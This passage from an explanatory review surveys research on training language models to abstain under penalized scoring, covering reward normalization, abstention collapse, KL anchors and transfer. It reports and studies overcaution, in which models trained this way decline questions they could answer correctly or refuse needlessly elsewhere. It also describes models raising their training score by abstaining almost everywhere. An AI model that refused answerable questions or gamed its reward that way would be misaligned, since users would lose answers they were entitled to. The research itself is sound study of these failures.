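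*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a success and explains an earlier failure. Jiayun Wu and co-workers had trained a model on randomly chosen thresholds and found that its rate of false answers hardly depended on the threshold in the prompt. The 2026 paper attributes this to the common practice of dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards so that every group has a similar influence.

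Suppose a group has five abstentions and three wrong answers. Before dividing by the standard deviation, each abstention has an advantage of +0.375 at λ = 1 and +3.375 at λ = 9, while each wrong answer has −0.625 or −5.625. The heavier penalty therefore pushes the model nine times as hard towards abstaining. But the standard deviation is also nine times as large at λ = 9, so after the division the advantages are +0.77 and −1.29 in both cases, and the size of the penalty no longer affects the update. The same happens in any group with two kinds of outcome, and the model learns nothing from a group with only one kind. The size of the penalty still has some effect only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which were rare in the researchers' runs and became rarer.

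TruthRL also divides by the standard deviation. This does less harm there because the penalty is always the same, so the model doesn't have to tell different penalties apart.

Leaving out the division creates a different problem, since questions with a high threshold then dominate the training. At a threshold of 90% an error loses nine points, and at 99% it would lose 99. He and colleagues therefore multiplied all the rewards at threshold t by

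$$(1-t)^b ,$$

where b rose gradually from 0 to 1 over the training run. At the start, a correct answer at a 90% threshold earned 1 and a wrong one lost 9. By the end, these had shrunk to 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying both by the same positive number doesn't change when answering pays, but it makes the later updates gentler.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with five passes over 30,000 mathematical and factual questions, using thresholds between 0 and 90%. On eight benchmarks, average abstention rose from about 19% at a threshold of 10% to 49% at a threshold of 90%. Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Results for their versions of TruthRL and Wu's method barely changed with the threshold. On competition mathematics, where they varied the threshold in steps of one percentage point, abstention rose steadily up to a threshold of 95%, beyond the range used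 in training.

This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn to use a stated threshold as a quantity. The model still fell short of the threshold, though. With a threshold of 90%, accuracy would have been above 90% if every answer had more than a 90% chance of being right, but it was about 81%. The shortfall was largest on obscure facts. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, accuracy averaged 38 percentage points below the requested level.

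The table compares how far each trained model moved. The ranges differ, so the figures are only a rough guide.

| | Training | Rise in abstention | As the threshold rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamadi and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, five penalties | 8 points | from 0% to 91% |
| Moon | Imitation, four thresholds | 59 points | from 30% to 75% |
| Terven and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, three thresholds | 2 points | from 65% to 85% |
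| He and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, many thresholds | 30 points | from 10% to 90% |

A large rise isn't enough by itself. Moon's model had the largest rise but gained nothing at a threshold of 75%, where always abstaining would have scored about the same.

The October papers conflict less than their results suggest. He and colleagues also trained a model with b at 1 throughout, the reward that Terven and colleagues used, and it hardly distinguished between thresholds of 10%, 50% and 90%. With b at 0, the model learned to distinguish them early, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. The scale of the reward may therefore partly explain Terven and colleagues' weak result. They also trained on 504 questions, used a narrower range of thresholds and allowed only short replies without extended reasoning, any of which may have contributed.

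Mohamadi and colleagues' model responded weakly even though they didn't divide by the standard deviation or scale down the penalties, so the explanation based on standard deviations doesn't fit their result. Their 3,994 training problems may have been too few or too easy. The model could already solve most problems of this kind, so many groups probably contained only correct answers, from which it could learn nothing about penalties.

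He and colleagues didn't train a separate model for each threshold, so it is also unclear how close their model's 30 points come to what separate training could achieve. Mohamadi and colleagues used 34 points as that yardstick. He and colleagues' summary scores don't help much, because they were about the same for every choice of b, including the one that failed to separate the thresholds. To learn whether a model follows a stated penalty, a developer has to look at how its abstentions change with the penalty.

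## Why can penalized training end in a model that answers nothing?

Training with the ternary reward can make a model abstain more than even a heavy penalty justifies. In the Reinforced Hesitation experiments, a small model trained with λ = 20 ended up abstaining on every logic puzzle, which earns a score of 0. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored the copy trained with λ = 10 at λ = 20, it averaged 0.56 points per puzzle.

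So training failed to find a much better policy that the same model could have learned. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen even though the ternary reward gives a score-maximizer the right incentives, and reproduces the collapse in language models.

### How hard questions silence easy ones

Suppose a model is right 25% of the time on the hard 80% of its training questions and 95% of the time on the easy 20%. With a wrong-answer penalty of λ = 4.5, the answering threshold is 82%. Answering a hard question loses 3.125 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.725. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which averages 0.145 points per question over the whole set, compared with −2.36 for answering everything.

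An exam candidate who could tell easy questions from hard ones could immediately start answering the easy ones and skipping the hard ones, because leaving one question blank doesn't make her less likely to answer the next. A model uses the same parameters for every question, so training it to abstain on hard questions also pushes it somewhat toward abstaining on easy ones. Training on easy questions pushes it toward answering, but there are more hard questions, and the choice between answering and abstaining affects the score more on each of them, so their combined push starts out about 17 times as strong. If the model doesn't yet separate the two kinds well, it becomes less likely to answer either.

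We might expect it to recover later, since it forgoes points whenever it abstains on an easy question. But the correction weakens as the model answers less. Let u be the probability that the model answers a question, p its chance of being right if it does, and m = (1+λ)p − λ the expected score from answering. The expected reward is then u·m. The model sets u through an internal number v, which can take any value:

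$$u=\frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}.$$

Training adjusts v according to how much the expected reward changes with it:

$$\frac{d(u\,m)}{dv}=u(1-u)\,m .$$

The factor u(1−u) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers one time in ten thousand. A model that rarely tries a question produces little evidence that it could answer it. If u is 0.1%, a group of eight replies is all abstentions 99.2% of the time. All eight then earn 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

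### Why the KL anchor doesn't prevent it

The KL anchor is meant to keep a model from drifting this far. If v₀ is the starting value of v and κ is the anchor's strength, the total push on v becomes

$$u(1-u)\,\bigl[\,m-\kappa\,(v-v_0)\,\bigr].$$

The anchor's term inside the brackets grows as the model drifts, as it should. But u(1−u) multiplies that term too, so the anchor's pull fades with the reward signal, by the same factor. Earlier researchers had described how the reward signal fades, but the result for the anchor is new.

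The anchor's penalty is also too small to stop a model from giving up answers altogether. For a model that starts out answering 88% of the time, never answering adds ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1, to the divergence that the anchor measures. Che and colleagues take typical anchor strengths to be between 0.001 and 0.05, so the anchor's penalty is at most about 0.1 points per question. In the example above, the model gains roughly two points per question by not answering. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would make the anchor's penalty grow without limit as the answer rate u approached zero, which would keep the model answering some questions, but developers don't usually measure it that way.

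Suppose each question had its own v. On an easy question m is positive, so v would rise from the start, and on a hard one it would fall. The push would still fade near u = 0, but only the hard questions would get there. Each v would settle at v₀ + m/κ, which is on the correct side for nearly every question if the anchor is weak. Che and colleagues prove that no collapse occurs in this case. The candidate's situation is similar, because she can treat each question separately.

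In this analysis, a model collapses into answering nothing only if answering everything loses points on average, the model's limited means of raising or lowering its probability of answering is shared across questions, and the model chooses between answering and abstaining during training. The proposed fix removes that choice by having the model always answer and report its confidence. The developer decides afterwards which answers to withhold.

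The shared mechanism slows recovery but doesn't rule it out. The model gradually learns to treat easy and hard questions differently, and eventually the difference is large enough that it starts answering the easy ones again. In simulations at λ = 4.5, recovery took about 33,000 units of training time in one setting. In two others, the model hadn't recovered after ten million.

A developer could easily miss the collapse because the average reward rises from well below 0 towards 0 as the model answers fewer and fewer questions. The developer has to watch coverage, the share of questions the model answers, to notice the problem.

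### Collapse within ten steps

To test the theory, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. They chose the questions so that the model was right 15–35% of the time on four fifths of them and at least 90% of the time on the rest. Each reply had to begin with one of two tokens, meaning "answer" or "refuse", so they could measure the exact probability of answering instead of estimating it from samples.

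In all three runs, the model's median probability of answering 500 easy questions kept out of training fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and was no higher than 0.00002 by step 8,000. The model retained the knowledge, since it was still right 94–97% of the time when the researchers forced it to answer. They collected 256 forced answers to each question at several points in training, and in every run accuracy stayed reliably above the 82% threshold on at least 432 of the 500 questions.

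Control runs repeated each original run with the same random numbers but removed the effect of the rewards on hard questions, while still applying the anchor to those questions. The median answering probability on easy questions stayed at 1.000. The rewards on hard questions had therefore caused the models in the original runs to stop answering easy ones.

At the end of the collapsed runs, the researchers used a fixed set of questions to measure the gradient, which determines how training changes the parameters. The reward's gradient was exactly 0, and the anchor's was below one billionth. In the control run, the reward's gradient had a length of 108.

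A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, also collapsed, although it abstained more often from the start, initially answering only 51% of the questions it could answer when given the option to abstain. By step 10, its median probability of answering easy questions had collapsed, and it stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps. Somewhere between steps 6,310 and 7,943, the model began answering again and the median returned to 1.0. The average was only 0.65, so the model still declined perhaps a third of the easy questions. In the control run, the median rose to 0.93 within ten steps and never dipped.

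The late recovery fits the theory, but it comes from a single run, so we don't know how typical its timing is. A developer who stopped at step 5,000 would have concluded that the collapse was permanent.

These experiments are good evidence that the mechanism is real, but weaker evidence that it is common. Both models belong to one family, and the researchers built the question mix to meet the theorem's condition. The forced choice of first token is a bigger departure from practice, because models usually phrase refusals in many ways, often after some reasoning. Nobody has tested whether collapse is as fast under those conditions. The proof doesn't strictly cover ordinary language models, which produce answers and refusals with the same parameters, so the evidence that the mechanism applies to them comes from the experiments.

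Che and colleagues offer a hint that many models could meet the condition. The public leaderboard AA-Omniscience scores models with λ = 1, and when it launched in 2025, at least 33 of its more than 36 frontier models scored below zero. If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below some fixed level, a negative score means training with the same penalty would at first make it abstain more often. But real models may not abstain so consistently, and an initial rise in abstention needn't end in collapse.

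### When the size of the penalty disappears

The full-model runs used plain advantages, without group normalization (dividing by the standard deviation). He et al. blamed this normalization for models that ignore a stated threshold. It can also change which threshold a model learns when the penalty is fixed.

Suppose a model has almost stopped answering a question, and only one of its eight replies is an answer. That reply earns r, and the seven abstentions earn 0. The group's average is r/8 and its standard deviation is |r|√7/8, so the advantage of the one answer is

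$$\frac{r-r/8}{|r|\sqrt{7}/8}=\pm\sqrt{7}\approx\pm 2.65 .$$

The reward r cancels out except for its sign, so a correct answer gets +2.65 and a wrong one gets −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 or 100. While answers are this rare, the model is effectively training with λ = 1, and the updates favor answering whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

If the model would get a question right 70% of the time, answering it at λ = 4.5 loses 0.65 points on average, so the model should abstain. But when only one reply in a group answers, that answer has an average advantage of 0.7 × 2.65 − 0.3 × 2.65 = +1.06, so training makes answering more likely. Once most groups contain several answers, the size of the penalty matters again and training makes answering less likely. If the question had its own parameter, the model would settle in between, answering at a rate roughly inversely proportional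 to the group size. The number of replies the developer chose to sample would then matter more than the penalty.

The evidence for this part is narrower, because Che and colleagues didn't train a full model with group normalization. They calculated the effect exactly and confirmed it by training a four-parameter component on top of an unchanged language model. Once answers were rare, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 all produced the same push. Raising the group size from 64 to 256 lowered the answering rate at which this began by a factor of 3.8, close to the predicted 4.

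Some training programs deal with silent groups by discarding any group in which every reply earned the same reward and sampling a new one. This makes each update more informative, but the program has to sample proportionally more replies, so the expected effect of the reward per sampled reply stays the same.

### The abstention trap

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) also saw early collapse, at a penalty of only 1. In *KARL*, they trained models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, using the same ternary reward as TruthRL. With a batch size of 64, the smallest they tried, the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning. With batch sizes of 128 and 256, accuracy also dropped early, but by less. They call this the "abstention trap".

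They attribute the collapse into answering nothing to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Early in training, these were the most common groups with both answers and abstentions, and in such a group an abstention always has a positive advantage. This describes what happened, but such groups are common because the models usually get these questions wrong, so much of the pressure to abstain is justified. The pressure does harm when it spreads to questions the model could have answered, and the mechanism that Che and colleagues describe explains that spread.

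In the main runs, training moved the models only part of the way toward answering nothing. The last column of the table gives the score at λ = 1, which is calculated from the other columns.

| | Correct | Abstains | Wrong | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −0.17 |
| Llama, ternary reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 0.23 |
| Llama, method of Gao and colleagues | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 0.26 |
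| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −0.22 |
| Qwen, ternary reward | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 0.07 |
| Qwen, method of Gao and colleagues | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 0.02 |

Qwen abstained on 83% of the questions and gave only half as many correct answers as before. Its score still improved under the rule used in training, and was slightly higher than with the method designed to keep the model from abstaining too often.

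That method scores an abstention the same as an error if any reply in the group is correct, and the same as a correct answer if none is. In a first stage of training, half the questions use the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, so that the model learns to answer before it learns to abstain. The method preserves more correct answers partly by lowering the confidence threshold for answering. A model that is right 30% of the time will produce at least one correct answer in eight attempts 94% of the time, so the method usually discourages abstaining on a question that a score-maximizer would skip at λ = 1.

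Gao and colleagues found that training can also get stuck with a model that always answers. When the first stage used only the right-or-wrong reward, Llama stopped abstaining, and the second stage couldn't reverse this because there were no abstentions left to reward. The factor u(1−u) is zero both when the model always answers and when it never answers.

### Why one run recovered and another didn't

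The same factor helps explain why the λ = 10 model in Reinforced Hesitation recovered after abstaining on 97% of the easier puzzles. Each training step used 256 puzzles with eight replies each, and about two thirds of the puzzles were easy. A model that answers 3% of those makes around 40 attempts per step, so it can still learn from its successes. If it answered with a probability of 0.0001, where the 7B model got stuck, it would make one attempt about every seven steps.

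The λ = 20 model may have stopped answering because it first had to learn to finish its reasoning. Before training, 25% of replies to easy puzzles and 90% of replies to hard ones hit the length limit. A reply without a readable answer lost 1.5 times the penalty, or 30 points here, while a correct answer earned only 1. "I don't know" was an easy way to avoid that loss. Mohamadi and colleagues didn't isolate this cause. Their main text reports universal abstention at λ = 20, but an appendix caption mentions only lower coverage.

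They had also switched off the KL anchor, so their runs can't show whether an anchor would have helped. They didn't use group normalization either, so the runs do suggest that a heavy penalty can make a model stop answering without it.

### Why TruthRL didn't collapse

In TruthRL, the Llama model that Wei and colleagues trained with the ternary reward still answered 76% of the questions when given search documents. Che and colleagues see no contradiction, because TruthRL used λ = 1, for which the correct threshold is already one half, so group normalization didn't shift it. The training questions may also have been easy enough that answering everything didn't lose points on average.

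They add that a rising reward can itself be a sign of collapse. The warning is fair in general, but it doesn't apply to TruthRL, whose model still answers three quarters of the questions.

Published results allow a rough check on the point about question difficulty. At λ = 1, answering loses points on average when fewer than half of the answers are right. The table compares four cases with the same reward.

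| | Share of answers right before training | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues: Llama, CRAG with search documents | 53% | 24% |
| Wei and colleagues: Llama, CRAG without documents | 47% | 45% |
| Gao and colleagues: Llama, Natural Questions | 41% | 54% |
| Gao and colleagues: Qwen, Natural Questions | 34% | 83% |

This order fits the theory. Only the first case is above one half, and it has the least abstention. But these results come from test questions rather than the training questions. A perfect score-maximizer would also abstain more on questions it knows less about, so the abstention rate alone can't distinguish good judgement from partial collapse. To tell them apart, researchers would have to force each trained model to answer the questions it declined and count how many it got right.

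## Does penalized training change what a model knows and how it behaves elsewhere?

An exam candidate's knowledge hardly changes during the exam, but a model's success rate can change during training, which can change whether it should answer or abstain. A model that gets a question right 30% of the time should abstain at λ = 1. If practice would raise its success rate to 70%, it should eventually answer, but it can only practice by attempting the question.

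A group of eight replies nearly always contains a correct answer if the model always answers this question, but only 22% of groups do if it answers a tenth of the time. Abstaining early can therefore be the right choice given the model's current ability and still prevent it from improving.

### Abstaining before learning to answer

This seems to have happened to the search agents in *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026). A search agent is a model that looks things up, often several times, before it answers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that required combining facts from different Wikipedia pages. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a fixed amount for a refusal.

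When refusing earned no reward, the trained agent answered 49.3% of the test questions correctly. When refusing earned 0.05, it refused 99.9% of them and got none right. At that reward, answering has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being correct is above 5%, and the first run suggests the agent could have reached nearly 50%. But a correct answer takes several good searches and a refusal takes only one sentence, so the untrained agent probably got reward more reliably by refusing and then stopped practicing how to answer.

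The researchers prevented this by first making the model more capable, having it imitate 5,000 worked examples from a stronger model. It then refused only 24% of the questions, even with a refusal reward of 0.2.

### Rewards that depend on the success rate

Zhang, Fan and colleagues also made the refusal reward depend on the question. Before this training they measured how often a model that never abstained got each question right. With that success rate p (counted as at least 5%), refusing earns

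$$1-p^{\gamma},$$

where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. For a question with p = 0.3, refusing earns 0.7 at γ = 1, so the agent should refuse. At γ = 0.2 it earns only about 0.21, so the agent should answer. The courage setting works much like a lower answering threshold, since the break-even success rate is 50% at γ = 1 and about 25% at γ = 0.2.

A second adjustment compares the agent's refusal rate in each batch with the rate expected from the initial measurements. If the expected rate is 20% and the agent refuses 60% of the time, the refusal reward for this question drops from 0.21 to −0.39. If it refuses 10% of the time, the reward rises to 0.61.

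This guards against the agent refusing everything, but it doesn't adjust as the agent learns, because the success rates date from before training. An agent that has improved has good reason to refuse less often than expected, yet it earns more for refusing.

With worked examples and an adjustable reward for refusing (γ = 0.2), 66.2% of the agent's answers were right, compared with 55.9% for an agent that earned nothing for refusing. Refusals rose from 1% to 19% of all questions, and correct answers fell from 55.2% to 52.9%. The adjustable reward had a smaller advantage over a fixed reward. At γ = 0.25, the agent refused 22.5% of the questions and answered 50.9% correctly, while the agent with a fixed reward of 0.2 refused 23.9% and answered 48.8% correctly. The best versions of the two methods both score about 0.30 points per question at λ = 1. The adjustable reward mattered most for the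 agent trained without worked examples, which still answered 45.9% of the questions correctly at γ = 0.2.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the current success rate instead. It starts from the ternary reward with λ = 1 and the usual division by the standard deviation, then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of attempts in the group that were correct.

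In a group with one correct answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions, the success rate p̂ among attempted answers is 25%, so the adjustment is +0.5 and the advantage of each abstention rises from +0.38 to +0.88. If the model later gets three of its four attempts right, the adjustment becomes −0.5 and the advantage drops from −0.38 to −0.88. Training therefore shifts from encouraging abstention to discouraging it as the model improves.

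Pan and colleagues justify the change by saying that a fixed reward treats all questions as equally difficult. That overstates the problem, because the ordinary advantage already changes sign at a success rate of 50%. Their adjustment changes sign at the same point, so it strengthens the existing effect without moving the threshold. It also can't help a model that has stopped answering, because a group of eight abstentions has no attempts from which to calculate p̂.

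They had first tried changing the reward, giving abstentions 1 − 2p̂. In the first example above, that raises the group's average reward and lowers the advantage of the one correct answer from 1.89 to 1.26. The model then learns less from rare successes on hard questions, the ones it most needs to learn from. After 20 training steps, the model trained this way was 0.76 percentage points less accurate than one trained with the ordinary ternary reward.

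Pan and colleagues trained on 656 factual questions and tested the result on the datasets in *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which include questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 72.7% with the fixed reward. A second measure combined how many unanswerable questions the model declined with how many of its abstentions were warranted. It improved on 17 of 31 test sets, but if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce at least 17 wins more than a third of the time. Each version was also trained only once, so the gain is at best small.

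### Lost knowledge or unwillingness to answer?

Penalized training often reduces the number of correct answers, but this doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost knowledge. It may be declining to answer questions it could answer correctly. The training may also have kept the model from improving, which a comparison with the untrained model won't reveal.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) give examples of these difficulties in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. They set the reward at 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. MedMCQA contains multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, while the MATH problems have open answers.

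| | Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstains | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MedMCQA | before training | 65.4% | 7.3% | 27.3% |
| | 0 | 55.7% | 16.0% | 27.0% |
| | 0.3 | 48.0% | 41.0% | 10.3% |
| Granite 2B, MedMCQA | before training | 44.8% | 6.6% | 48.6% |
| | 0 | 15.0% | 78.0% | 6.0% |
| | 0.3 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite 2B, MATH | before training | 46.0% | 0% | 54.0% |
| | −0.25 | 66.0% | 0% | 34.0% |
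| | −0.5, after learning to abstain | 35.0% | 39.0% | 26.0% |

With a reward of 0 for declining, Qwen gave about 10 percentage points fewer correct answers and hardly any fewer wrong ones, which is a bad trade at any penalty. With a reward of 0.3, its correct and wrong answers fell by about the same amount. If its ability hadn't changed, it would have got about half of the additional declined questions right. Declining them was reasonable, because a reward of 0.3 puts the answering threshold at 65%. But Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so differences of several points could be chance, and they didn't make the models answer the declined questions.

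Granite almost never abstained on MATH, so training had almost no abstentions to reinforce and mostly taught it to solve problems. Its correct answers rose from 46% to 66%. In the last row, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on data in which they had replaced 30% of the correct answers, chosen at random, with "I don't know". This version gave half as many wrong answers as the untrained model, but its share of correct answers was 11 percentage points lower. That was 31 points below the 66% Granite reached without the initial fine-tuning.

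The model was also right on only 57% of the problems it chose to answer, so unwillingness to answer can't be the whole explanation. Jha and colleagues suspect that too many "I don't know" targets damage the model before reinforcement learning begins. The model may also have learned less because it made fewer attempts. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

On short factual questions, the ternary reward can improve answers as well as teach abstention. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models trained with TruthRL, the fixed ternary reward at λ = 1, corrected more errors than they introduced on the questions they still answered, a net gain of about 5 per 100 answers. Training on accuracy alone, with no credit for abstaining, raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points. Since the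 test questions weren't used in training, the models probably became better at retrieving facts they had already stored.

The same researchers trained separate models with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. In eight of nine comparisons, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points across the three. But Jha and colleagues' Granite model went from never abstaining to always abstaining over a narrower range of rewards than this, so a developer can't assume that a given reward will reduce the number of correct answers by a predictable amount.

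Making a trained model answer is the clearest way to tell whether it has lost knowledge or only learned to abstain. When Che and colleagues did this with their collapsed models, the models still got the easy questions right. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applied the same test to a model that abstained selectively. That model was trained with a reward of 1 if nothing in its reply contradicted documents retrieved from the web, and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns as much as a correct answer.

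| Qwen3-8B | PopQA, before | PopQA, after | GPQA, before | GPQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, when allowed to abstain | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| Share of answers that are right | 22.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 60.9% |
| Correct, when made to answer | 20.2% | 20.6% | 48.2% | 48.8% |

After training, the model abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions, but when it was required to answer, it got as many right as before. Comparing the two conditions suggests it would have got only about 5% of the declined PopQA questions right. This is good evidence that training can make a model answer much less often without erasing its knowledge.

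A model that only maximized its score would abstain on every question under this reward, because no answer can earn more than "I don't know". The KL anchor has to prevent that. In the ideal solution, training removes the wrong replies and keeps the others in their original proportions. If a model originally gives 60% correct answers, 39% wrong ones and 1% abstentions, it ends up answering correctly about 98% of the time and abstaining on the rest. A model that starts with 2% correct answers, 93% wrong ones and 5% abstentions ends up abstaining about 71% of the time.

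In Che and colleagues' analysis, the anchor failed to prevent collapse because abstaining more greatly increased the reward. Here, a model that gives only correct or abstaining replies already gets the full reward, so abstaining more gains it nothing and moves it further from its starting version. Even a weak anchor can then make a difference. If the anchor is too weak, though, the model gives very short replies, as Chen and colleagues found in a separate comparison.

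### Does the change stay within the trained task?

A candidate who skips questions in a penalized exam can go home and guess freely at a pub quiz. Training leaves no such boundary.

Even ordinary training on reasoning can make models worse at declining to answer questions that have no answer. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which developers train reasoning models.

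In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems with a right-or-wrong reward, and all four refused fewer unanswerable questions afterward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. The models may still have detected that something was wrong. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally detect that a problem is unsolvable without saying so in their answers.

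Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. They had a model alter solvable problems, for example by removing a necessary detail, and rewarded "I don't know" as the correct response. The training contained only mathematics, but the models also began refusing unanswerable factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?" Qwen2.5-7B refused 1% of such questions when trained without the altered problems and 94% when trained with them. The refusal rate rose from 9% to 99% in its instruction-tuned version and from 1% to 70% in Llama 3.1 8B.

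These are the largest transfer effects in this literature, but the factual test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%. The mathematics tests included solvable problems, and accuracy on them mostly fell by 5 percentage points or less, with losses of up to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems. The models therefore didn't refuse everything in mathematics, but the study didn't test whether they would refuse factual questions that have answers.

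The reward also trains a different skill than penalized scoring does. On a solvable problem, refusing and answering wrongly both earn 0, so a model that is unsure of its solution should still guess. The model learns to recognize questions that have no answer rather than questions it can't answer itself.

Mixing unanswerable questions into the training data doesn't always work, either. Zhang, Fan and colleagues trained their search agents on data with 30% unanswerable questions. The agent that began with worked examples was still overconfident and refused only 1.8% of the test questions, while the one that began without them refused too often, at 52.2%.

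### Needless refusals and longer tasks

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) tested directly for needless refusals in *Abstain-R1*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on solvable and unsolvable mathematics problems, then checked how often it said "I don't know" to answerable questions in other subjects. They report a modest rise in needless refusals on PopQA and little change in accuracy.

That is encouraging, but the reward was designed to prevent this problem. On an answerable question, "I don't know" lost a point and a wrong answer lost nothing, the reverse of penalized scoring. The model was also first trained to imitate about 4,600 examples covering medicine, world knowledge and other subjects, so its behavior on factual questions didn't come from mathematics training alone.

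Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, had less success with transfer. They trained models to answer questions about who held a position or was married to whom at a given time, or to reply "No Answer" when the passage had no valid answer. Reinforcement learning improved abstention on these questions compared with imitation alone, but the skill was hard to transfer to general tests such as MMLU and SQuAD. The training also encouraged overconfidence, perhaps partly because an exact answer earned twice as much reward as a correct refusal.

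The experiment by Pan and colleagues comes closer to testing what penalized scoring does elsewhere. They trained models only on factual questions that had answers, but many of their test questions had none. After training with the ordinary ternary reward, Llama declined 65.5% of unanswerable mathematics problems and 46.7% of questions with false premises. On an ambiguity test, about a fifth of its abstentions were needless. The published comparison leaves out the untrained model, so we can't tell how much of this behavior came from the training.

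For long answers, the best evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained a model on real users' requests for factual information. After training, the average number of claims in the model's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model had learned to leave out doubtful details without refusing the whole request.

It also kept its other skills. Its average over ten benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions went from 61.6 to 62.2, while a smaller version's average fell from 58.7 to 58.2. The researchers stopped training if any benchmark dropped by more than 10%, so these results depend partly on monitoring and don't show that a model would keep its other skills without it. Under a different factuality reward, which gave credit for the share of supported claims, the larger model's score for open-ended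 replies fell from 54.7 to 42.2.

Developers should worry most about whether training with penalized scoring on short factual questions makes a model refuse needlessly in long conversations or tool use, but none of these studies measures such refusals before and after that training. The search-agent experiments involve tools, but the researchers trained and tested on the same kind of task. There is also little evidence about questions without a definite answer. According to *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026), earlier work on teaching abstention by reinforcement learning, including TruthRL and Reinforced Hesitation, used only tasks where success can be checked. Training on factual questions such as birthdays may not teach a model to judge when the evidence is too thin to tell a user whether to accept a job offer.

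### Is a curriculum the better comparison?

One could reply that a training run resembles a whole curriculum, and that an exam corresponds only to the final benchmark. A single exam barely changes a student, but years of schooling do. A student who faces penalized exams throughout her degree, as the Dutch medical students did, may become more careful in other settings too.

This comparison is better in some ways because it allows knowledge and caution to develop together and makes the order of teaching matter. A teacher wouldn't normally reward beginners for declining every exercise. The same reasoning applies to the search agents that first imitated worked examples and the models that Gao and colleagues taught to answer before teaching them to abstain.

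But students and models differ in what happens after they skip a question. A student can look up the answer that evening and get it right next time, while in the reinforcement learning described here, the model sees only scores for its own replies, never the correct answer. Students also know that the deduction applies only to the exam, and can decide that a patient or a friend needs a best guess. A model has to learn that distinction from the situations its developers include in training.

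We also don't know whether years of penalized exams make students more cautious outside exams, or by how much. The exam studies discussed earlier measured only scores and omissions.

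## Can the decision to answer be made outside the model?

An exam candidate decides for herself which questions to leave blank. The examiner can't see how sure she is of each answer, or make her retake the exam dozens of times to see which answers change. A developer can estimate a model's confidence in each answer and ask it the same question repeatedly, so a separate program can decide which answers to withhold. It also matters less who makes the decision. Some examiners want to test a candidate's judgement, but a user who reads "I don't know" has no reason to care whether it came from the model or a separate program.

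The simplest way to move the decision outside the model is to apply a threshold to its confidence. The model answers every question and gives some measure of its confidence. The developer tests it on questions with known answers, checks how often it is right at each level of confidence, and corrects the confidence levels to match. If answers with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, 90% is corrected to 70%. A short program then shows the answer if the corrected confidence is above t and "I don't know" otherwise.

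If the decision is made outside the model, the model no longer has to compare its confidence with the threshold t, a step that many models get wrong when the rule is in the prompt. Raising t can only reduce the number of answers, and the same model can be used for every penalty. It is still difficult to get a confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Rescoring finished models

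Wang and colleagues applied a threshold to the confidence stated by already trained models, without correcting it first. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.688 to −0.004. DeepSeek-V3.2-Think's score rose from −0.610 to −0.033, but Qwen3-Next-Think's rose less, from −0.790 to −0.369.

The models that scored closest to zero probably stated confidence below the threshold on most questions, so the rule withheld nearly all their answers. Qwen3-Next-Think was usually wrong but very confident, so the rule allowed many of its wrong answers. The external rule therefore prevented large losses but didn't gain any points.

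Moon did correct the numbers. The measure of confidence was the "True" probability from the self-checks described earlier. The table compares an external threshold on this measure with the prompt that stated the rule and added the line about replying "I abstain". It gives averages for the 12 small versions on 500 questions, with scores converted to penalized scoring. (The versions answered different numbers of questions, so the averages don't multiply out exactly.)

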